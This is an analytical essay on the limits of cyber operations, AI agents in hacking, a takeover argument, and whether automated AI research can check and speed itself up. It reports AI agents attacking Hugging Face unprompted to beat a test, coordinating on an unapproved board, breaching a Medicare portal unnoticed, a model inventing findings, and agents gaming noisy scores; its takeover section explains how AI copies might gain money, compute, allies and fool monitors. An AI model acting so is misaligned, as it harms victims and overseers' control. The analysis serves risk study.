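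About $3.45 billion still had not been frozen. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies responsibility. The unfrozen money equals more than a tenth of North Korea's annual economic output, which South Korean estimates put at around $30 billion.

NotPetya was self-spreading software that destroyed data. Russian military hackers spread it by hiding it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. According to *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's 2021 study of five Russian cyber operations, it cut Ukraine's economic output for 2017 by about 0.5%, or a little over $500 million. NotPetya did not stop Ukraine from moving closer to the European Union, and the United States responded with sanctions.

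Stuxnet, which most experts believe the United States and Israel created, changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* concludes that Stuxnet failed if its goal was to destroy all the centrifuges, but may have succeeded for a while if its goal was to break some of them and delay the plant without detection. Iran replaced the broken machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

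The blackout in western Ukraine had even less effect. Staff restored power by switching to manual control, and the country lost about 0.015% of a day's electricity. In these five cases, theft gained the attackers the most. The attacks on equipment took the longest to prepare and had little lasting effect.

### Why speed, intensity and control conflict

Maschmeyer argues that hacking is a form of subversion, because the hacker secretly misuses a system that somebody else designed and can take back. As a result, the aims of speed, intensity and control conflict. *Speed* is how soon the operation produces its effect after work on it begins. *Intensity* combines the severity of the effect with the number of targets. *Control* is the hacker's hold over the system and the consequences.

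Maschmeyer expects a cyber operation that does well on two of three aims, speed, a large effect and tight control, to do badly on the third, and calls this the subversive trilemma. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. A larger effect requires wider or deeper access, which makes discovery more likely. Tight control requires longer preparation and usually means fewer targets.

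The best evidence comes from two operations in 2017 in which the same hackers used largely the same code. NotPetya took six months to prepare and then got out of control, damaging Russia's own state oil company along with its intended victims. The hackers spent twelve months preparing its successor, BadRabbit, made its damage reversible and did not let it spread automatically. BadRabbit stayed under control but reached only about 200 targets, and Maschmeyer found no sign that it helped Russia.

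The evidence from the power grid is weaker. In December 2016 the same group attacked the grid again, this time in Kyiv, with software that could have damaged equipment. The hackers made an error with network addresses, so the most harmful part failed, and staff restored power in 75 minutes. Maschmeyer counts 31 months of preparation for this attack and 19 for the first, and concludes that greater intensity made the hackers slower. But the 31 months include the first 19, so the second attack took only 12 more, and the hackers may also have become faster with practice.

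Five operations against one country, four of them by one group, can't show how strict the trade-off is. Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) maintained in a reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

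The Binance theft fits the theory less well. It took under five months, hit the chosen target and produced an enormous gain. Theft is easier than sabotage in one respect, since thieves need control for only a few hours and don't have to make a government change its policy. The trilemma therefore seems a better guide to coercion than to theft.

### The case against cyber war

The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war has to be potentially lethal, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose. He argued that no cyber attack had met all three conditions, and classed the known attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. This is partly a point about definitions, because a country can lose a great deal through attacks that don't count as war.

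Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) argues that damage from a cyber attack is usually temporary, so the attacker gains little unless it can use soldiers or some other means to exploit the disruption while it lasts. It is also hard to threaten anyone with a cyber attack because, unlike displaying tanks, revealing how the attack would work lets the enemy fix the vulnerability it relies on.

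Lindsay studied Stuxnet and concluded that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, and that they are harder to build than most people assume, which makes defence more feasible.

Russia's conflict with Ukraine supports the sceptics. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with troops and local allies, and Maschmeyer found no evidence that cyber operations contributed. The five later cyber operations didn't change Ukraine's course either. In February 2022, a few months after Maschmeyer's article appeared, Russia invaded with a conventional army.

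### Which limits depend on skilled labour?

All of this evidence comes from operations in which scarce human experts did most of the work. AI reduces the need for those experts, so the sceptics' reasons need to be tested separately.

| Limit | Example | Does cheap skilled labour remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how the target works | 14 months between reaching the Ukrainian grid's control systems and the blackout | Mostly |
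| Threatening without giving the method away | A revealed flaw soon gets a patch | Partly, because replacements become cheaper |
| Staying hidden | More than half of Stuxnet's development cost, by one estimate | Partly |
| Facts about the target that outsiders can't look up | The address error in the 2016 grid attack | Partly |
| Recovery | Power back within six hours | No |
| Retaliation | US sanctions and criminal charges after NotPetya | No |
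| The need for force | Crimea | No |

The estimate for Stuxnet comes from the security expert Ralph Langner, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013). Stuxnet's makers wanted the damage to look like ordinary breakdowns. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can avoid the expense of disguising the damage, and AI can now do more of the work for attackers who want to stay hidden.

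Faster preparation also makes it easier to stay hidden. Suppose the owner of a network has a 5% chance each month of noticing an intruder. The chance of staying hidden for 19 months is 0.95^19, or 38%. If AI agents cut the preparation to one month, the chance rises to 95%. Better skill can therefore improve both speed and control. This is consistent with the trilemma, which describes the trade-off at a given level of skill. The gain will be smaller if fast agents attract attention, for example by sending several requests a second. But noticing an intruder isn't always enough to stop an attack. The Ukrainian power companies all detected the hackers months before the blackout, and none acted.

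Unknown details of the target are a harder problem. Breaking in is a checkable task, but using the access to cause a chosen physical effect often isn't. An attacker can't test whether a command will damage a particular substation without a copy of its equipment, a very good simulation, or access to the substation itself. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on the same type of centrifuge as the ones they were targeting.

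How quickly a victim recovers depends on its preparations. Ukraine's staff could operate the grid by hand because their equipment dated from Soviet times, and a more automated grid might have stayed down longer. AI might also let attackers strike more often. If a utility needs six hours to restore power and attackers succeed once a week, its customers lack power 3.6% of the time (6/168). That would do far more harm than a single blackout, but the utility could respond by disconnecting its controls from the network and running everything by hand.

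Governments have so far retaliated mildly for cyberattacks. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, reports that in simulated crises even national security experts rarely escalate in response to cyber acts alone. The record may be misleading, though, because the attacks did limited harm. A government whose cities had gone without power for a month would presumably be much more willing to use force.

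AI does not reduce the need for force unless it can also supply or direct soldiers. A hacker can shut down a port's computers, for example, but people with weapons still decide who uses the port.

### What AI agents have done so far

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed account of a spying campaign run mostly by AI. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes overseeing one to four hours of the agents' work, mainly to approve the next stage.

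Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them. By then the hackers had apparently passed some of their access to other teams.

Anthropic's evidence has limits. The company could see only what the group did with Claude, and it did not publish the technical traces outsiders would need to check its account. It also sells the same model for defence. Even so, later cases make the central finding more believable.

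Anthropic's September 2026 report describes lone criminals running campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. In one case, agents did nearly all the work and collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours. The Russian spies had agents rebuild their tools automatically whenever security software detected them. People still chose the targets and reviewed what to take. In a separate study of 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that skill at organising AI agents, rather than technical skill, now sets the most dangerous users apart.

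This supports the idea that AI removes the shortage of labour. The gains were still the familiar ones, mainly data, access and money from extortion.

In 2026 AI agents also broke into other organisations' systems without orders. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. They were trying to work out how to get past a test of hacking ability.

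The agents coordinated a large attack on a real company to get a better test result, not money or lasting control. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

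A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The delay is more worrying than the damage as evidence of what agents could do, because defenders can't stop an intrusion they don't know about.

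### Could AI take over through computers alone?

The best-known argument that it could is in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The argument requires only that very large numbers of AI systems with roughly human skills all work towards taking power, and doesn't assume that AI is much cleverer than people.

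Training an AI model takes far more computing than running one copy, so the computers that trained it can afterwards run a great many copies. Suppose training takes 10^30 calculations and one copy needs 10^14 calculations a second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so one copy uses about 3 × 10^21 calculations a year. The computing used for training could therefore run 10^30 / (3 × 10^21), or about 300 million, copies for a year. Karnofsky's estimate is also several hundred million.

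These copies could earn or steal money online and use it to pay for more computers and more copies. They could also recruit people by paying, persuading, deceiving or blackmailing them. Human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, giving the AI systems a physical base that the authorities had no obvious reason to search. The AI systems could use this base to acquire or develop weapons. Karnofsky thinks that a hostile population about as large as humanity, with similar skills, would threaten civilisation even if its members had no bodies.

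Recent events make parts of this more plausible. The Binance hackers deceived an engineer over video and took billions of dollars. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents organised themselves without human direction.

The main reply is that every step passes through institutions that can freeze money, disconnect computers or arrest people. The step from money to copies is an example. If an advanced AI chip rents for $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year, the $3.45 billion of Binance money that nobody had frozen would rent about 197,000 chips for a year. With ten copies on each chip, that makes about two million copies, less than 1% of Karnofsky's number. A customer renting that many chips would also be one of the biggest in the industry, and the cloud company would want to know who was paying.

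The largest theft on record therefore wouldn't buy enough computing power to run anywhere near the hundreds of millions of AI systems in the argument. To run that many, the AI systems would need to keep using their developer's computers, and the developer could turn them off if it realised what was happening. Human helpers are a weakness too, since they can lose their nerve or talk to the police.

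But institutions have to notice an attack in time and be able to reach the people responsible. The Binance hackers took the first 233 million units of one cryptocurrency in four minutes, and kept taking money for hours after the company began responding. The United States charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but it can't arrest them while they stay in Russia. North Korea also protects its hackers. An AI system with a government's protection could keep much more of what it took, but the government would control its electricity.

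The reply also depends on the people who freeze accounts and shut down computers being able to trust their own tools. The Binance hackers used one of the company's internal AI tools to get further into its systems. If banks, cloud companies and police forces come to rely on AI agents to watch for suspicious activity, an AI system that could mislead those agents, or that supplied them, would face much less resistance than the Binance thieves did.

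## How checkable is machine learning research compared with coding?

A computer can check much of the code in AI research as well as any other code, but it is much less able to check the research itself. An experiment costs more and takes longer than a software test, and its result is less certain. Even so, in 2026 AI did better than experienced researchers at raising scores that somebody had already chosen. It did much worse at judging which research was worth doing.

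### A unit test and an experiment

A *unit test* runs one small piece of a program and compares the output with the right answer. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is an experiment. Researchers train a model with some change, such as a new way of filtering its training text, and compare its benchmark score with that of a model trained without it.

| | Unit test | Machine learning experiment |
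|---|---|---|
| Cost | A fraction of a cent | A few dollars for a tiny model, many millions for a full training run |
| Delay | Seconds | Minutes to months |
| Noise | Usually the same result every time | The score shifts with the choice of questions and with chance events in training |
| Do small results hold at large scale? | Usually, because the same code runs in the product | Often not |
| Does it measure what people want? | Only for the cases in the test | Only as far as the benchmark resembles real use |

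Results from small models can mislead researchers about large ones. Suppose a filter keeps the best tenth of the available web text. A small model that needs only a twentieth of the original amount will probably improve, because it now trains only on good pages. A large model that needs half of the original amount would have to train on the same pages five times, and might have learned more from the unfiltered text.

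### How many questions a one-point gain takes

Suppose a model answers 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly and a changed version answers 71%. Each answer scores 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If each model answers its own random set of *n* questions, the difference between their average scores has a variance of about 2 × 0.21/*n*. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is therefore √(0.42/*n*). By the usual 95% standard, researchers accept a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For a one-point difference,

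1.96 × √(0.42/*n*) = 0.01, so *n* = 0.42 × (1.96/0.01)² ≈ 16,000

A programmer needs only one run of a failing unit test to know that something is wrong. Researchers who have each model answer about 16,000 questions will still miss a true gain of one point about half the time, because the measured gain will come out below one point. For an 80% chance of detecting it, they need about 33,000 questions per model.

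A comparison needs far fewer questions when both models answer the same ones, because only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the difference between their scores. If these make up 10% of the total, about 3,800 questions are enough.

Adding test questions doesn't remove the noise from training, though. A model starts training from random numbers and reads its data in a random order, so training it twice gives two slightly different scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of one point, researchers have to train each version about eight times to confirm a one-point gain. They can do that with a small model, but nobody repeats a full-scale training run eight times to check one idea.

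### Which research work a computer can check

| Work | What can check it | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Faster low-level code and research tools | A comparison with the slower version, and a stopwatch | Nearly as well as for other code |
| Small experiments with a good metric | A benchmark score, with repeated runs | Fairly well |
| Full training runs | Smaller runs first, then the run itself | Poorly, with one attempt costing millions |
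| Choosing a research direction | Expert opinion, or the results years later | Very poorly, since nobody sees what the rejected directions would have given |
| Judging safety | Benchmarks and audits | Fairly well for known failures, badly for unknown ones |

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research lists the parts of AI research that suit the test-and-fix loop. One is writing a fast version of an exactly specified design. For example, the heavy arithmetic in AI runs in small programs on the chips, called kernels. An agent can rewrite a kernel, check on small examples that it gives the same results as a slow version known to be right, and time both. The list also includes well-specified internal tools, and experiments with prompts where a good, cheap benchmark exists.

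Speeding up a full training run is harder to check. Some methods save time by letting chips work from slightly outdated information instead of waiting for one another. This may make the finished model worse, and only an expensive run will show by how much. Greenblatt is unsure about building practice tasks for training, because it is hard to tell whether a task is sound or how much harm a flawed one does.

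Greenblatt thinks most current AI research falls outside the loop, because it needs either costly computing or good judgement. In Greenblatt's trials, agents got much less done on AI research than on the large software projects. On a research task to improve something already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They mostly tweaked what was there, and had trouble finding good ideas and deciding how long to spend on each.

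### Designing experiments with a score to aim at

*Research taste* is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing and at interpreting the results. *TastyBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this skill in *TasteVal*. Each of their eight tasks had a goal and a score. They keep the real tasks secret, but one they designed and didn't use was to choose about a tenth of a large collection of web text, in nine languages, for training a small model. The researcher being tested, a person or an AI, only described experiments. A separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, wrote and ran them on a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip. After each experiment, the researcher read the results and planned the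 next, up to 40 hours of chip time. The final score came from data the researcher never saw.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the field first. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to reaching in about 17 hours a score that took the expert 40. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, most of which was salary. The model refused one of the eight tasks, so its result covers seven.

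The figure of 2.3 measures the model's efficiency, not the quality of its results. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. The two rates can differ this much because progress often slows towards the end of an attempt. If the expert's last 20 hours brought only a small improvement, a slightly better researcher could pass the expert's final score in half the time.

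The models also handled noise worse than the experts. In the records Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start.

An AI system also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, so the result may not reflect a limit specific to AI. People may rarely invent anything in 40 hours of chip time, or these tasks may not have required it.

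In April 2026, Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from matching top experts at getting results from expensive resources. Six months later, Opus 5.5 had matched them on small experiments with a clear score. The forecast could still be right for large training runs, which TasteVal doesn't cover.

### Fixing failures that a benchmark can measure

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score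 and tried again.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together and takes the root, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. This matters because fixes developed on only one benchmark didn't carry over to others. When agents worked on several benchmarks, the top method for each of the ten failures also helped on a benchmark they had never seen.

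For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, for example, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

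The comparison was set up heavily in the agents' favour. The human researchers couldn't see how an idea performed and then revise it, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical scoring error of two points, the top scorer would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. It is harder to explain by these advantages why agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

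The fixes may also have had side effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer write-up of the same study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's other abilities. But they tested each ability with only 200 to 300 questions, so the check missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but it is unlikely to explain all ten.

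The researchers identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. Resubmitting doesn't help on a unit test that gives the same result every time.

Most of this work used models with two to seven billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, but Chen and colleagues also tried a much larger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. The early version had already received some of that training, so its score can't be credited entirely to the data Sonnet 5 chose.

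### Judging research that nobody has scored

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good AI safety proposal from a weaker one. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them rated each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their ratings. Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a rater's preference between two proposals only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for preferences that the rater felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs with a clear gap between the ratings, and estimated that a typical researcher would choose the preferred proposal in 77% of them.

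Claude Fable 5 chose it 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models did about as well as chance. According to Baig and colleagues, some models changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this.

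With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so Fable 5's score of 60% is only just distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance here, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that people beat chance only after talking to each other, which the models couldn't do. The reply conceded this but said it is fairer to vary how long a model reasons. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved consistently. A more basic limit is that nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the raters could still be right about which project would have worked.

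*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing AI proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. They took up many of the same topics and general methods as the human researchers, but matched the ideas in the papers at only about 18% of the human level. When experts rated proposals and papers without knowing which were which, they gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these proposals were not just ahead of their time. The AI proposals trailed the papers most on likelihood of success.

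Hong describes a November 2026 test in which Epoch AI gave models whole assignments from its own work, instead of single judgements. No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so self-grading is a poor substitute when a task has no score.

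### Why the same model can do well on TasteVal and badly on TASTE

Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, but on four of the TasteVal tasks it was about as efficient as the best expert (a multiplier of 1.12), so the gap must come mostly from differences between the tests.

In TasteVal the goal is fixed and every experiment returns a score, so a researcher with mediocre judgement can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. If one idea in ten helps, picking one at random succeeds 10% of the time, but testing 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one that helps (1 − 0.9^30). In TASTE a model makes one choice and gets no feedback on it, and the models in *IdeaTaste* likewise wrote proposals without testing them.

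If this is right, models should do worse on TasteVal without the score. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on four tasks by hiding both the scoring method and the practice scores. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall could be chance, and the comparison favored the experts, who had been able to see their scores. Still, the model kept about half of its efficiency, mostly by building its own tests from public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test. This suggests that a good model can partly replace a missing score when the goal is reasonably clear.

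Research taste matters more when each attempt takes more time and money. An agent can test a hundred versions of a kernel in a morning, so it hardly matters if 95 of them are bad. But a lab that can afford only one full training run every few months has to pick a good design in advance, guided only by smaller experiments.

Safety research is split in the same way. Agents were able to reduce deception because benchmarks for it already existed. If nobody has noticed a failure yet, agents have no score to improve. A model may also hide its misbehaviour during a test, which makes a good score less reassuring. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that, for this reason, safety research may be harder to speed up than research on AI's abilities. Safety research could then fall behind if AI speeds up its own development.

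### Can AI learn research taste from past experiments?

Training research taste directly is slow, because each attempt requires an experiment. A record of past experiments makes part of research taste checkable without running new ones. A model reads the description of an old experiment and predicts the result, and a computer compares the prediction with what happened. This check takes a moment even if the experiment took a week, and the same record can be used repeatedly.

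Models can already make such predictions to some extent. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their own study, given the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is the typical change between experiments. Random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it by late 2030, though labs could speed this up by training models specifically to make these predictions.

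AI labs have the best material for such training because their private records include failures. Published papers mostly report successes, and a model may already have been trained on them, so it could be recalling the results instead of predicting them.

Even a lab's records contain only the experiments that somebody thought worth running, so they can't show whether an untried kind of design would have worked. They also contain far more small experiments than full training runs, so a model trained on them would learn least about the most expensive decisions. Records of whole research directions are worse still, since there are few of them and a popular direction may have succeeded because hundreds of people worked on it.

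Training on experts' opinions would fill some of these gaps, but it would teach a model what researchers like, which may differ from what works. Baig and colleagues found 53% agreement, so the labels would also be poor unless the raters talked to each other first.

Much therefore depends on whether taste learned on small, well-recorded experiments carries over to large ones. Greenblatt thinks taste doesn't currently carry over well between fields, but moving from cheaper to more expensive tasks within a field might not be very hard. Human researchers learn in a similar way, working on smaller experiments before they direct a full training run, though they get advice from people who have already directed one.

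## Can automated AI research speed itself up?

AI research is the best case for the software reply. It happens mostly on computers, and it produces more capable AI, which may also be better at tasks that no computer can score. An AI might help build another that runs companies well, even if it can't do so itself.

The pace of AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled since late 2025, though researchers disagree about how much of the increase was caused by AI. Whether such a speed-up can sustain itself depends heavily on whether experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do, and the data on that are poor.

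### The feedback loop as an equation

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much a given amount of computing can do. If *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI. Let *R* be the research input, or the amount of research work going on. In a standard model from the economics of innovation,

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra researchers help. At *λ* = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52% faster (2^0.6 = 1.52), because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At *β* = 0.5, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by 29% unless the research input rises.

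Now suppose AI does all the research. When *S* doubles, the same chips supply twice as much research, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(*λ* − *β*), which rises with *S* if *λ* is greater than *β* and falls if *λ* is smaller. In the table, the first doubling of *S* always takes a year.

| | *λ* | *β* | Change in growth rate per doubling of *S* | Length of the tenth doubling |
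|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of human researchers | 0.6 | 0.5 | −29% | About 23 years |
| AI researchers | 0.6 | 0.5 | +7% | About 6 months |
| AI researchers, with ideas getting harder to find more quickly | 0.6 | 0.75 | −10% | About 2.5 years |

Progress can sustain its own acceleration and still speed up fairly slowly. In the middle row, the growth rate takes about seven and a half years to double.

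In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether fully automated research would pass this threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the report among studies suggesting that software progress doesn't accelerate by itself, so any acceleration has to come from the extra labour that AI supplies.

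Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate a much faster case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). With *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, the growth rate rises by 31% at each doubling. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

Those two values are averages from a 2025 study of three subfields of AI, which measured research labour by the number of published authors. Growth speeds up only if the ratio *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. The study's central estimates of the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three subfields the 90% interval included values below 1. A *λ* of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, while the standard model assumes *λ* is at most 1. With *λ* capped at 1 and the same ratio, the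 17 months become about 23, which is still very fast. The result therefore depends much more on whether the ratio exceeds 1 than on the exact value of *λ*.

### More copies or better ones

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already run about 20 million AI researchers if its models were good enough. The leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a person a working day. The estimate could be off by about a factor of ten either way.

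But the simple model assumes that enough weak researchers can equal a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that enough first-year students could then do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead splits progress into efficiency, which sets how much research a chip supplies, and capability, which sets the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, more AI copies work on the tasks AI can already do, but people still limit progress on the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with less computing for each.

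Capability and efficiency therefore both have to improve fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each as a return that must exceed 1, and estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress sustained its own acceleration in 49% of simulations. That figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

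### Experiments need chips too

Tadepalli's model, like the calculation by Chan and colleagues, leaves out the computing that experiments use. Suppose the research input combines labour *L* with experimental computing *E*:

*R* = *L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45

These exponents come from a model by Greenblatt. If AI labour grows with *S* but *E* stays fixed, the exponent on *S* from research falls from 0.6 to 0.33 (0.6 × 0.55). This is below the *β* of 0.5, so the growth rate falls by 11% each time *S* doubles instead of rising by 7%.

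Research input is limited if labour can't easily replace experiments, just as software output is limited when code is plentiful but review is scarce. If even unlimited AI labour could only double *R*, the growth rate would rise by at most 52%. By the time *S* had grown 2.3-fold, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas would have cancelled that whole gain.

However, better software can also reduce the computing each experiment needs. Suppose a full training run takes 1,000 units of computing, a useful experiment takes 10, and a lab has 10,000 units for experiments, enough for 1,000 of them. Then a new method halves the computing needed to reach any given quality. If experiments on models of the old quality are still informative, each now takes 5 units and the lab can run 2,000. But the lab may still use 1,000 units for its full run, to get a better model. If experiments have to stay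 at 1% of that size to be informative, each still takes 10 units and the lab can still run only 1,000.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well extra labour can make up for scarce computing in AI research. In the baseline model, labour and computing replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop the acceleration. When Whitfill and Wu account for experiments that grow with frontier models, the estimated elasticity of substitution falls to about zero, meaning that extra labour is nearly useless without extra computing. They had little data on research computing and wages. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

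The evidence is mixed. Researchers already use much smaller models to predict how large ones will perform, and AI might find better ways to do this. Research taste also helps, because a model that picks experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as an expert gets 2.3 times as much from the same chips, at least in small experiments. But some improvements make a big difference only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little.

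Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training computing. With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. They also suggest a more hopeful reading of the record, which is that labs may have found methods suited to growing scale because their scale was growing. If computing stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work without it.

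If experiments have to grow with frontier models, the 17-month and 49% figures are both too optimistic. The worked example suggests this requirement alone could determine whether the loop speeds up or slows down.

### How close is current AI to the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how near AI research already is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is

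return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. The paper assumes both grow about threefold a year, which makes the return 1. The figure of 6.5 measures how strongly the index responds to better algorithms. Each extra index point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5).

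When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true figure is twofold, the gain is about 4% per point.

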